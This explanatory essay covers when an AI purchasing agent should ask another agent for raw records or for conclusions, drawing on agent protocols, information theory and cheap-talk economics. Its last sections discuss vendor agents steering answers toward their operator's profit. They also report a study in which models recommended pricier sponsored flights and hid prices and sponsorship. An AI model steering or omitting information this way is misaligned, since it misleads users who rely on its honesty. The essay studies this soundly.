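# When AI agents should request raw data and when another agent's conclusions

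## What one agent can ask another for

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions toward a goal, such as searching a database, calling other software or placing an order. Agents often need information that another organisation holds, and that organisation may run an agent too. The first agent can ask the second for an answer, or for the records behind the answer so that it can interpret them itself. An answer is short and may draw on expertise that the asker lacks, but it can leave out something the asker needed, and the asker may have no way to tell. Records let the asker check for itself, but they take time to read, and an asker that reads them carelessly can end up worse informed than if it had received a good answer.

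A company that runs cold-storage warehouses wants to order several thousand temperature sensors. Its purchasing agent asks a sensor manufacturer's agent, "How often do your temperature sensors fail?" The buyer's agent is the *asking agent*, the one that needs information and will act on it for its *principal*, the person or organisation it works for. The manufacturer's agent is the *answering agent*, the one that holds the information or controls access to it. It is also a *vendor's agent*, because a seller or supplier runs it.

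The question is ambiguous. A sensor can fail by going dead or by reporting readings that have drifted two degrees from the truth. "How often" could mean per year, per thousand hours of use or over the life of the product. The count could cover every unit shipped or only the units that customers returned. Someone has to settle these points before calculating a number, and the form of the reply largely determines which agent does.

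### Six forms of the same reply

Suppose that, by a fair count of the manufacturer's records, about 2% of the units fail each year. The vendor's agent could convey this in at least six ways.

| Form of reply | What arrives | What the buyer's agent can check |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | Every unit shipped, with serial number, date, site conditions and any fault reports | The rate under its own definition of failure, and how the rate varies with age or temperature. Faults that customers never reported stay invisible |
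| Selected records | Fault reports from a few dozen cold-storage sites | The details of each report, though not how the vendor's agent chose them or what share of all units they cover |
| Computed rate | "2% of units fail per year" | Whether the figure meets a limit or beats a competitor's, provided both count the same way |
| Finding with record identifiers | "2% per year", plus the numbers of the return tickets and the name of the shipment table | Whether the cited records exist and yield the figure |
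| Bare verdict | "The sensors are reliable" | Nothing in the reply. The buyer's agent can only ask how good earlier verdicts from this source were |
| Recommendation | "Order the standard model" | Whether the advice fits what the buyer already knows |

The full log and the selected records are *raw data*, meaning records as the devices, technicians or customers produced them, before anyone interpreted them for this question. Raw data can still be biased. A log of returned units has no entry for customers who threw a dead sensor away, and a selection depends on the judgment of whoever made it, even if every record in it is genuine.

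A *conclusion* is an interpreted answer, such as a verdict, a probability, a summary or a recommendation. The computed rate looks like data, but it is also a conclusion, because somebody had to choose a definition of failure, a period and a denominator to produce it. The verdict "reliable" adds a judgment that 2% is low enough, but the buyer's agent doesn't know for whom. A recommendation also depends on how much harm a failure would do to the buyer, which the vendor's agent has probably had to guess. A buyer shipping vaccines needs a more reliable sensor than one shipping onions, because a failure would do more harm.

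The finding with record identifiers is a *supported finding*, a conclusion that identifies the records it rests on so that the receiver can check it. It is nearly as short as the bare rate. Its value depends on whether the buyer's agent can open those records. Even if it can, the vendor's agent may have left out tickets that should have been counted.

An agent with the full log can compute the rate, and with the rate and a threshold it can reach the verdict, but it cannot recover the log from the verdict. An asking agent that accepts a verdict therefore also accepts every choice made in reaching it, including any it would have made differently.

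Explanations are somewhat separate from all six forms. *What Do Agents Communicate?* (Chun and Ahmed, 2026) sorts the messages of cooperating agents into five categories: an answer, the reasoning that led to it, verification of that reasoning, a reference to another agent's contribution, and a statement that the answer is unchanged. None of these categories covers raw records. The agents were solving benchmark problems in mathematics, question answering and code, where nobody held a private log, whereas a vendor's agent does hold one. If the vendor's agent adds its reasoning to the rate ("returned units divided by units shipped in 2025"), the buyer's agent can object to the method, for instance because it ignores units that drift but are never returned, but it still cannot check the two counts.

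### How the request travels

Two open standards cover most of the technical mechanisms for such requests. One, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects AI applications to external systems, including data sources such as files and databases and tools such as search engines and calculators (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The organisation with the data or tool runs a server, and the AI application connects to it as a client. According to MCP's *Overview* (2026), a server can expose resources, prompts and tools. The previous revision of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) describes resources as context and data for the user or the model, prompts as templated messages and workflows, and tools as functions for the model.

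The manufacturer could offer its fault log as a resource, or offer a tool that searches the log by model and date. The current Model Context Protocol specification is dated 28 July 2026. In a sample call from its release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the client names a tool, "search", and passes it one argument, "otters". Since that release, each request has included the protocol version and the client's identity, so the server no longer has to store session information.

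The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, connects one agent to another. Version 1.0 froze on 12 March 2026. A Korean-language guide from September, *A2A 프로토콜* (2026), lists 1.0.1 as the newest release, which corrects errors in the text. The standard defines four objects (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). An Agent Card is a public file that describes what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. A Message consists of parts, which can be text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data. A Task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, and an Artifact is what the task produces.

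The purchasing agent would read the manufacturer's card at a fixed address on its website and send the question as a message. The vendor's agent could reply immediately with a message. For longer work, it could open a task, which passes through states such as "working" and "completed" and produces an artifact. Another state marks tasks that need more input, and the vendor's agent could use it to ask what the buyer means by "fail".

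The buyer's agent never sees how the other side did the work. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes this a design principle called "opaque execution," in which agents collaborate "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations." According to Ghumare, the caller therefore cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This protects the vendor's systems and trade secrets, but it also means the buyer's agent cannot tell from the exchange whether the 2% came from a query over the whole log or from a marketing sheet.

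In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (2026), Rachel Neriya Schifter of the cloud data company Eon distinguishes MCP from A2A by who decides what the answer means. An MCP server returns rows for the caller to interpret, while an agent that receives a question over A2A decides which tables to join and how to define the metric. Eon has found that even within one company, teams and regions can legitimately define "active customer" differently. Definitions of "failed sensor" can vary at least as much between two companies.

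Eon's rule describes common practice, but neither protocol enforces it. An MCP tool can return a verdict that another model computed behind the server, and an A2A artifact can contain the complete fault log as a file, so choosing a protocol does not settle whether the buyer should ask for the log or the rate. Giri Venkatesan of the software company Solace said in a talk that the Agentic AI Foundation summarised in July 2026, "MCP is a tool contract, nothing more." The designer still has to decide whether to put interpretation in each agent, in a layer that several agents share, or behind a separate decision service.

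It is hard to tell how often companies' agents question each other this way. A2A Protocol's own announcement, *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), claims the backing of over 150 organisations and production use in supply chains and financial services. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, counts only five of 22 AI firms using it. Dougherty (2026), in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*, likes the protocol but describes its usage as low and says the most advanced multi-agent workflows run on a single machine. The lower estimates are probably the better guide to traffic between companies, because backing a standard takes little effort. For now, when an agent relies on another agent's conclusion, the two usually belong to the same system.

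### A subagent and a vendor's agent

A *subagent* is an agent that takes over part of another agent's job and works for the same principal. The purchasing agent might send one to read three hundred pages of sensor data sheets and report back in half a page. Eon's assistant works this way: a root agent picks a specialist, passes the question on and assembles the reply. About twenty of the specialists run in the same service as the root agent. Eon also lets customers plug in agents their own teams built, on frameworks Eon doesn't run and with source code Eon will never see. Schifter says that you can call a stranger's agent but can't import it, and this is also true of a vendor's agent.

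A subagent can lose information by accident. It may drop the remark that the manufacturer tested at room temperature, or mistake a figure per thousand hours for one per year. These errors can be serious, but nobody gains from them. A designer who finds one can read the subagent's working, change its instructions and run it again.

A vendor's agent can make every one of these mistakes, and its operator may profit from some of them. *Steering* is a shift in an agent's answer toward what makes its operator money, and it doesn't require a false statement. The vendor's agent could start the count after last year's redesign, leave out units that customers "mishandled", or answer a question about failures with the word "reliable". The buyer's designer can't inspect the agent's instructions or rerun it on the full log, and so may not be able to tell steering from honest error.

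*The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) describes a related case, in which agents that win work by reporting their own quality have a reason to inflate it. The paper therefore proposes labelling each claim by its basis: the agent's own word, performance measured in actual use, the attestation of a trusted third party, or an external benchmark. For the sensors, the manufacturer's 2% is its own word, the buyer's experience with an earlier order is performance in use, and a certificate from a testing laboratory is third-party attestation. The paper also proposes a separate label for whether anybody checked a particular output, since a capable agent can still return a wrong number.

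Who owns an agent is only a rough guide to its interests. A sales department's agent may have its own targets even though it works for the same company as the purchasing agent, while an independent laboratory's agent belongs to an outsider who gains little whatever the answer is. The designer should ask who would benefit from a wrong answer, and in which direction it would have to be wrong.

### What the choice depends on

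Whether a conclusion is enough depends largely on the decision the receiver has to make. A message is *sufficient* when it lets the receiver decide as well as the full data would. If the buyer will accept any sensor with a yearly failure rate below 5%, an honest report of 2% is sufficient and the log adds nothing. The same report may be insufficient if the 2% is an average over all customers and the buyer's warehouses run at minus 25 degrees. *Reporting loss* measures how much predictive accuracy the receiver gives up when it gets exact conclusions instead of the underlying data. Exact conclusions are free of mistakes and dishonesty, so any loss occurs because they contain less information than the data.

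Raw data is less useful to an agent that interprets it badly. A fault log may run to millions of rows and use codes that only the manufacturer's technicians understand, and an agent that counts every battery change as a failure will reject a good sensor. The vendor's agent may know that one bad batch caused most of the returns. But the vendor wants the sale, so the buyer has to weigh the agent's knowledge of the data against the vendor's interest in presenting it favorably.

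A claim can also lose qualifications as it passes between agents. Each passage of information from one agent to the next is a *handoff*. If the vendor's agent gives the failure rate to the buyer's subagent, which reports it to the purchasing agent, a qualification can be lost at either handoff. *Provenance* is the record of where a claim came from and which steps it passed through. Without it, the purchasing agent can't tell who counted the failures. Eon had this problem in production. Schifter calls provenance the biggest gap the team found in A2A, which didn't carry enough of it for a second person to check an answer, so Eon wrote its own extension.

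The buyer may also be unable to get the log, because it can contain other customers' names or faults that the manufacturer wants to discuss with its lawyers before disclosing. The technology for granting access is also unfinished. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *The New MCP Roadmap*, write that MCP's authorisation still centres on a person who approves access in a browser, and they list a standard way for servers to recognise and trust agents' identities as future work. Browser approval is poorly suited to a purchasing agent that runs overnight, when nobody is there to approve access.

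A *spot check*, an inspection of records that the asking agent picks at random, is a middle option between requesting the whole log and taking the vendor's word. The buyer's agent could accept the 2%, draw a hundred serial numbers at random from the shipment list and ask for the history of each. The buyer's agent has to draw the numbers itself, because if the vendor's agent picks them, the buyer is again getting selected records and can't know what was left out.

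## Checking whether a conclusion can carry what the decision needs

The failure rate can be computed from the fault log but not the other way round, so a reader that never makes mistakes does at least as well with the log as with the rate, whatever it has to decide. The designer needs to know whether the rate is sufficient for the decision at hand.

### What processing cannot add

*Comparison of Experiments* (1951), by the statistician David Blackwell, is the source of the standard way to compare two sources of information. The paper treats a source as an experiment whose outcome depends partly on an unknown state of the world. Following a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, it calls one experiment *more informative* than another if someone who observes the first can do at least as well as someone who observes the second in every decision problem, whatever the available actions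 and losses.

The paper tied this definition to a more mechanical property. Suppose someone who has seen the outcome of experiment A can apply a fixed rule, using random draws if necessary but no further knowledge of the world, to produce an outcome that behaves exactly like the outcome of experiment B. Then A is more informative than B, because anyone who has A's outcome can produce such an outcome and decide from that. The failure rate can be produced from the fault log in this way, with division as the rule. In 1951 Blackwell proved the converse only for problems with two possible states. Sherman and Stein then established the equivalence for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof that did not require the number of outcomes to be finite.

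Many pairs of sources can't be ranked. Take the failure rate over all customers and a set of fault reports from forty cold-storage sites, neither of which can be derived from the other. A buyer with freezers might prefer the reports, and a wholesaler who sells to everyone might prefer the rate. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) explains that measuring how much information each source preserves doesn't resolve such cases, because the choice depends on how much of that information is relevant to the decision.

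The *data-processing inequality* is the corresponding result for amounts of information. Let Y be the unknown fact, X the data and Z anything computed from X alone. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures how much, on average, seeing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The inequality is

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X),

and the two sides are equal only if Z keeps everything that X contained about Y.

Both results apply only to a conclusion drawn entirely from the data. If the vendor's agent knows about a bad batch and the log doesn't record batches, an answer that takes the batch into account uses information the log lacks, so neither theorem implies that the log is more useful. The buyer's agent would do best to ask for both the log and the batch information.

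### The same limit for networks of agents

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, applied this reasoning to systems in which several language models pass work along. They modeled such a system as a network without loops, in which each agent receives messages from earlier agents, may observe a fresh signal such as a database record or a tool's output, and sends a message onward until the last agent acts. They proved that "without new exogenous signals", meaning signals from outside the network, no such network can outperform a single ideal decision maker who sees everything the network saw. This holds because the final action depends on the truth only through the signals that entered, so the whole network is equivalent to one noisy function of those signals.

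A critic or reviewer that rereads the same material therefore can't improve on the best decision an ideal reader could make from it, while running a test or querying a database can. For the purchasing agent, the manufacturer's log is new information, so consulting the vendor may help a great deal. Having a second agent comment on the vendor's answer adds nothing an ideal reader couldn't already get from that answer, unless the second agent has evidence of its own.

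The proof doesn't rule out practical gains from a second look, since real agents make errors that a reviewer might catch, but it doesn't rule out harm either. Chun and Ahmed ran benchmark experiments in which every agent sees the same question. Masking the answers in the agents' messages raised accuracy on mathematics problems by about 17 points in one system, and masking the reasoning lowered it by almost 19 points in another. Both effects varied in direction between systems and tasks.

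Ao and colleagues also tested language models on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. A single agent using gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 90.7% correctly. With the same model, accuracy was 41.2% for a relay of two agents, 43.5% for three and 22.5% for five. With o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, accuracy fell from 89.9% for one agent to 37.0% for three.

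These drops overstate what is lost in ordinary delegation. The first agent in the three-agent relay had to write two or three paragraphs of analysis without answering the question. The second agent saw only that analysis, the third saw only the second agent's text, and neither saw the question. The researchers intended this design to isolate what the messages carry, but a purchasing agent that asks about sensors at least knows what it asked.

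On 50 of the questions, Ao and colleagues compared the prose relay with one that passed along a probability for each of the four choices. The probability relay scored 75.2% and the prose relay 58.1%. They attribute the gap to the format of the message, but some of it may come from the instructions. The first agent in the prose relay was not allowed to answer the question, which an agent in effect does when it reports probabilities.

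Their test of new signals is cleaner, and it shows that a source helps if it holds information the reader lacks. They invented 200 entities, so the model could not know about them from training, and put the facts in a database. Accuracy was 24.3% without the database, about what guessing would give, and 82.7% with it. On MMLU questions, accuracy with access to Wikipedia was 87.2%, slightly below the model's score without it.

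### Two honest reports that settle nothing

An exact probability can sometimes replace the raw data. Blackwell proved that replacing an experiment's outcome with the probabilities it implies for the possible states, starting from equal odds, loses nothing for any decision about those states. So if the buyer only needs to know whether the sensors will work in its warehouses, and only the vendor's agent has evidence about that, an honest and exact probability is as useful to the buyer as the whole log. A verdict such as "reliable" is less useful because it could mean 60% or 99%.

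This fails when the asking agent has evidence too. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example. One agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. Both types are equally likely, and the order and the delivery are independent. If each agent is asked for the probability that the two match, it can only answer 50%, whichever type it sees. Both answers are honest and exact, but even together they don't help determine whether the connectors match. If the agents instead tell each other which type they saw, they know the answer for certain.

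To measure this kind of loss, Chu and Shen score predictions by *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 100% for the true outcome costs 0, and a forecast of 50% costs log 2, or about 0.693 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Let Y be the yes-or-no fact to predict, S the information that all agents share, U the agents' private evidence, and P the list of exact probabilities that the agents would each report. The reporting loss is

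Δ = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U) = I(Y; U | S, P).

H is the uncertainty about Y that remains given some information, and it equals the lowest expected log loss achievable with that information. The first term is the lowest loss achievable from the reports, and the second is the lowest achievable from the evidence. The expression on the right is how much the evidence would still reveal about Y to someone who had already read all the reports. Ao and colleagues derived the same expression for messages of any kind. For the connectors, the first term is log 2 and the second is 0, so the reports lose all the information the evidence contains about Y.

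A larger version of the task resembles a real purchase. An order specifies a connector, a capacity and a temperature, and a product is compatible if its connector matches and its capacity and temperature ratings meet the requirements. Of the 64 combinations, the researchers used four for development and 60 for testing. They ran Alibaba's Qwen3.5 at 9 and 27 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. Each model got 44 of the 60 right when the agents reported probabilities and a formula combined them, and all 60 when the agents passed on the specifications themselves.

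The 44 is barely better than always giving the same answer. By the task's rules, 46 of the 64 combinations are incompatible, so an agent that always answered "incompatible" would be right 72% of the time, against 73% for the pooled reports. A better model wouldn't have helped, since both Qwen models had already reported the exact probabilities that their evidence implied. A message with three attributes from each side, far less than a full log, solved the task.

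Chu and Shen then checked whether the formula predicts how much real models lose by using reports instead of facts. They built nine versions of a task with different reporting losses, from 0 to 0.693 nats. For the larger Qwen model, the measured loss was within 0.020 nats of Δ in all nine. The smaller model's loss deviated much more because it made mistakes both in its reports and in reading the facts.

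Agreement between the agents is no safeguard, since the two agents with the connectors both estimate 50%. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) proves that two honest, rational estimators who trade estimates until they agree will also be close to the truth if their evidence consists of *substitutes*, meaning that one side's evidence is worth less to someone who already has the other's. The connector types are instead *complements*, because each is worthless alone but settles the question when combined with the other.

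### When probabilities are enough

Three instruments monitor a machine for faults. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Before any readings, the chance of a fault is 50%. Two instruments indicate a fault and one doesn't, so three agents, each reading one instrument, report the chance of a fault as 70%, 70% and 30%.

The natural step is to average the reports, which gives 57%. That is wrong. The correct method works with odds, the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault. A reading that indicates a fault multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a reading that doesn't multiplies them by 3/7. Starting from odds of 1,

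1 × 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3,

which corresponds to 70%. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so people usually describe this as adding log-odds. One of the two fault readings cancels the reading that disagrees, and the other remains. Averaging fails because it treats each report as an opinion about the same evidence when each is in fact a separate piece of evidence. If all three instruments indicated a fault, the average would still be 70%, while the correct answer is 93%.

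Adding log-odds has its own error when the agents share evidence. Suppose all three agents also know the result of an inspection that is right 75% of the time, and it indicated a fault. Each agent includes the inspection in its report, so adding the reports counts it three times. Chu and Shen use a correction that earlier work by Bordley and Dietrich established:

log-odds of the joint answer = sum of the reported log-odds − (n − 1) × log-odds from the shared evidence alone,

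where n is the number of reports. With the inspection included, the agents report 87.5%, 87.5% and about 56%, or odds of 7, 7 and 9/7. The product is 63. Dividing by the inspection's odds of 3 twice gives 7, or 87.5%.

| Evidence | Average | Log-odds added | Log-odds added and corrected | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three instruments indicate a fault | 57% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| All three indicate a fault | 70% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
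| Two of three, plus a shared inspection that indicates a fault | 77% | 98% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

Chu and Shen ran this task with all 32 combinations of readings and inspection quality. The corrected rule recovered the exact answer every time with both Qwen models, and did as well as passing on the readings. With the 75% inspection, the correction lowered log loss from 0.638 to 0.398 nats. Gemma did a little worse than the ideal because eight of its 96 individual reports were wrong.

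The correction works only if the readings are independent given the true state of the machine, and if someone knows what the agents share. Within one company, the designer can usually arrange this. A buyer who collects opinions from several vendors' agents often doesn't know which agents relied on the same test report.

### Stating the question before the data are sent

In the connector task, the agents knew what each other needed. Often the agent holding the data doesn't know what the other agent needs, and then it may send the wrong part. Chu and Shen tested this with a lookup task. One agent knew an error code, and another held a manual with a yes-or-no service decision for each of 16 or 64 codes. Their messages could total at most 64 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

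When the holder of the manual had to send rows without knowing the code, a fixed rule sent as many as would fit, which was seven. These included the relevant row in only 29 of 100 cases. In the other 71, the final reader had to guess, helped a little by knowing that exactly half of the entries called for service. With either Qwen model, the reader was right in 74 of the 100 cases. When the agent with the code spoke first, the holder sent the one relevant row and the reader was right in all 100. When everyone knew the code from the start, both methods scored 100.

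Communication complexity theory predicts this gap. If an agent must send a single message about a table of 64 yes-or-no entries without knowing which entry the asker needs, the message needs a number of bits proportional to the size of the table to answer reliably. If the asker goes first, it can identify the entry with 6 bits and the agent can answer with 1.

Asking first loses its advantage once the whole table fits within the token limit. The researchers also wrote the table in hexadecimal, where each character stands for four yes-or-no entries, so that all 64 entries fitted. Sending everything then got 50 of 50 correct, the same as asking first. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens had the same effect with the ordinary format.

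An extra round also uses more computation and adds a step where the agents can fail. Asking first took three model calls instead of one, and with the larger Qwen model it used about 12,200 tokens of processing per case instead of 4,700. Gemma's asking agent left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges, so asking first scored 35 of 50, compared with 37 for the fixed rule. Gemma's reader answered correctly in all 16 cases where it received both the code and the right row.

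For the sensors, an agent could ask, "How many units of this model failed within two years at sites below minus 20 degrees, counting a drift of two degrees as a failure?" The vendor's agent can then pick a few hundred rows out of millions. If the request is only "Send us your reliability data," the vendor decides what to send. However, the vendor can tell from the precise question which answer would win the order.

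### Four questions before accepting a conclusion

These results suggest four things to settle before the buyer's agent decides what to request. All four concern what an honest answer could contain, so they apply even to a subagent with no interests of its own.

*Is the evidence independent of what others hold?* A testing laboratory's measurements and the manufacturer's field log are roughly independent, so the buyer can combine a probability from each. But suppose two resellers both relied on the manufacturer's data sheet, and each reports a 90% chance that the sensor is suitable. If the buyer starts from even odds and adds their log-odds, it gets almost 99%. The right answer is still 90%, because both reports use the same piece of evidence. Where the buyer can't rule out overlap, it should at least ask what evidence each answer is based on.

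*Does the meaning of the evidence depend on facts that only the asker has?* The buyer knows that its warehouses run at minus 25 degrees and that its old data loggers accept only one kind of connector. If the vendor's agent works out the probability that the sensor will suit a typical customer, the answer may be accurate but useless to this buyer. The buyer can describe its warehouses to the vendor's agent and then ask for a probability, or it can keep those details private and ask for the sensor's ratings and its faults broken down by temperature.

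*Has the buyer settled on the question?* A buyer that knows its question can ask it and get a short answer. If it is still finding out what could go wrong, it can't yet say which row it needs. For example, it might learn that most faults follow a power cut only by reading the records, because a failure rate wouldn't show that pattern.

*Will the buyer reuse the answer?* *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) distinguishes a signal's value for one decision from Blackwell's ordering, which ranks one signal above another only if it is at least as useful for every decision. "Below 5%" is enough for a buyer whose limit is 5%, but useless a month later if a vaccine maker rents the warehouse and insists on 1%. The figure of 2% would still be useful then, though it wouldn't help anyone plan how many spare sensors to stock each winter. An answer that combined well with the buyer's own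 evidence for one decision may not do so for the next, because two signals can usually be either substitutes or complements, depending on the decision (*Informational Substitutes*, 2017).

The buyer seldom needs the full log, even when the answer to one of these questions is unfavourable. For the second question, a few attributes may be enough, as they were in the compatibility task. The best reason to obtain and keep the records is to reuse them for later decisions, because nobody can list those decisions in advance.

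### Why the limit does not settle the choice

All of this applies to a reader that draws the right inference from whatever it receives. Language models don't always do that, and a reader that makes mistakes can be worse off with more information.

*Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) gives an example that also applies to the sensors. A buyer gains 20 if it orders sensors that suit it, loses 30 if it orders sensors that don't, and gets 0 if it doesn't order. It should order only if the chance that they suit it is above 60%. The chance starts at 50%, so without further information the buyer doesn't order. Some data then arrive that should raise the chance to 56.25%, which is still too low. The buyer overreacts, raises its estimate to 62.5% and orders. Its expected result is 0.5625 × 20 − 0.4375 × 30, a loss of about 1.9, compared with 0 if it had never received the data.

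Whitmeyer proved that this is a general hazard. No rule that systematically distorts correct beliefs guarantees, as Bayes' rule does, both that more information never hurts and that there is always some decision in which it helps. Underreaction is milder, because an agent that moves its beliefs too little never does worse with information than with none, but it can do worse with detailed evidence than with a coarser version of it. An accurate conclusion from the vendor's agent could protect the buyer's agent from either mistake.

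Processing can also let a reader use data that it couldn't have used raw. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines usable information as how much the data improves the best predictions a particular reader can make with the models available to it. In the paper's example, an encrypted message contains as much information as the plain text under Shannon's theory, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. A reader who can't decrypt the message gets almost nothing from it, so decryption creates usable information for that reader. A fault log full of technicians' codes is a less extreme case, and the vendor's agent may be the only one that can decode it.

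Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) denies any violation, since processing only makes existing information easier to use. The two papers describe different quantities. Shannon's inequality holds for the total information in the data but not for the part a limited reader can extract. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make the same distinction and give the example of mathematicians, who derive new knowledge from axioms without outside information.

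How much a summary helps depends on which model writes it. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) studied systems in which one model condenses a long text and another answers from the condensed version. It estimated how much information about the original each summary kept, and found that this strongly predicted the quality of the final answers. A summarising model with 7 billion parameters was 1.6 times as accurate as one with 1.5 billion from the same family, and its summaries were 4.6 times as concise.

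Chu and Shen observed the opposite problem, a complete message that the reader couldn't fully use. They sent the larger Qwen model a query and the full table of 1,024 hexadecimal entries. The model answered 22 of 25 cases correctly with a reasoning limit of 4,096 tokens, and all 25 with a limit of 32,768. Asking first also gave 25 of 25, with the 4,096-token limit and a much shorter message, but used about eight times as much total processing as the run that scored 22.

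A weak enough model can do better with lossy reports than with complete facts. In six of the nine graded tasks, the smaller Qwen model scored better with pooled probabilities than with all the facts. This happened because 19 of its 288 answers from the facts were invalid, and each invalid answer was heavily penalized. Most were invalid because the stated answer contradicted the model's own probability. Without the invalid answers, the model scored better with the facts in every setting.

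A designer can use Chu and Shen's control to find out which problem an agent has. The designer tests the buyer's agent on past purchases with known outcomes, running it twice on each, once with all the relevant records and once with only the conclusion. If the agent fails even with the records, it needs more reasoning time, a better format or someone else's interpretation. If it succeeds with the records but fails with the conclusion, the conclusion omits something the agent needs, and the agent should ask for the underlying facts.

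## Estimating how the other agent's interests shape its answer

A sensor manufacturer profits when buyers think its sensors are slightly better than they are, so its agent may exaggerate their quality. A buyer that expects this will give the agent's answers less weight. This protects the buyer from exaggeration but also makes it disregard true figures, so a conflict of interest can deprive the buyer of information even if nobody ends up believing a falsehood.

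### What a biased sender can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and sends a message about it to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call such a message *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to send and the receiver can't verify it. In equilibrium, when neither party could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

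For the sensors, let θ be how well the manufacturer's product suits cold warehouses, from 0 (useless) to 1 (ideal), with every value equally likely. The vendor's agent knows θ. The buyer decides what share *a* of this year's sensors to order from the manufacturer, and the best share for the buyer is θ itself. The manufacturer's ideal share is larger by *b*, its bias. It doesn't want an unlimited order, perhaps because oversold sensors come back as returns. Each party's loss is the squared distance between *a* and its ideal share, which is (a − θ)² for the buyer and (a − θ − b)² for the manufacturer.

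If the buyer believed exact figures, the vendor's agent would report θ + b and the manufacturer would get the order it wants. A buyer that expected this would subtract b, the agent would add more to compensate, and the figures would become uninformative. Coarse messages are more stable because an agent limited to "poor", "fair" and "good" can exaggerate only by a whole category, and that may produce a larger order than even the manufacturer wants.

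The cut-offs between categories lie where the manufacturer would be equally happy with either message. The buyer responds to each message by ordering the midpoint of its interval. From these two conditions Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, derives the rule

next cut-off = 2 × current cut-off − previous cut-off + 4b.

Each interval is therefore wider than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest has width w, then N intervals have a total width of Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, N different messages are possible only if

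2N(N − 1)b < 1.

At b = 0.05 the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. The lowest interval is (1 − 0.6)/3 wide, or about 0.13, and the next cut-off is at about 0.47. The buyer orders 7% of its sensors after "poor", 30% after "fair" and 73% after "good". At the first cut-off the manufacturer would like an order of 18%, halfway between 7% and 30%, so it gains nothing by switching between "poor" and "fair".

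| Bias b | Most messages possible | Cut-offs | Buyer's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.29 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between the share the buyer orders and the share that would be best for the buyer. With one message, the buyer learns nothing and always orders half. These are best cases, because there is always another equilibrium in which the buyer ignores every message and the agent has no reason to send informative ones.

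Bad news is more precise than good news in this model. At b = 0.05, "poor" narrows θ to about an eighth of the range, while "good" covers more than half of it. The manufacturer also loses from its own bias, since its expected loss is the buyer's loss plus b². It would gain if it could make exact figures believable, for instance by letting the buyer check them. The model doesn't cover checkable evidence, because it assumes that the sender can send any message whatever the truth is.

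The same sender may answer some questions more honestly than others. In an example from Wolitzky, the truth is equally likely to be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The vendor's agent can report the true value as long as b is at most 0.125, since even the smallest lie would raise the order by 0.25. So a buyer may do better to ask which of four certification classes a sensor passed than to ask for a score out of 100.

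If a vendor always wants the buyer to order, however unsuitable the product, the buyer learns nothing from its messages about quality, but the vendor can still give useful comparisons. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller earns the same from either of two products and truthfully reports which one is better for the buyer. The report raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains too. The purchasing agent could therefore ask which of two models drifts less at minus 25 degrees, provided the manufacturer earns about the same on both.

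### Models with instructions to sell

The sender in the theory calculates its advantage perfectly. A language model may steer more or less than that sender would, depending on its training and instructions. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, encouraged but did not require each model to favour airlines that paid the site a commission. The model then had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price.

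Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. These were leading models in late 2025, and their successors may behave differently. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor, so a buyer that mentions a generous budget may get a more biased answer.

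In a second experiment, the user asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But when the models mentioned the alternative, they left out its price 21% of the time on average and failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time. A buyer that only checks the stated facts would have found nothing wrong with these answers.

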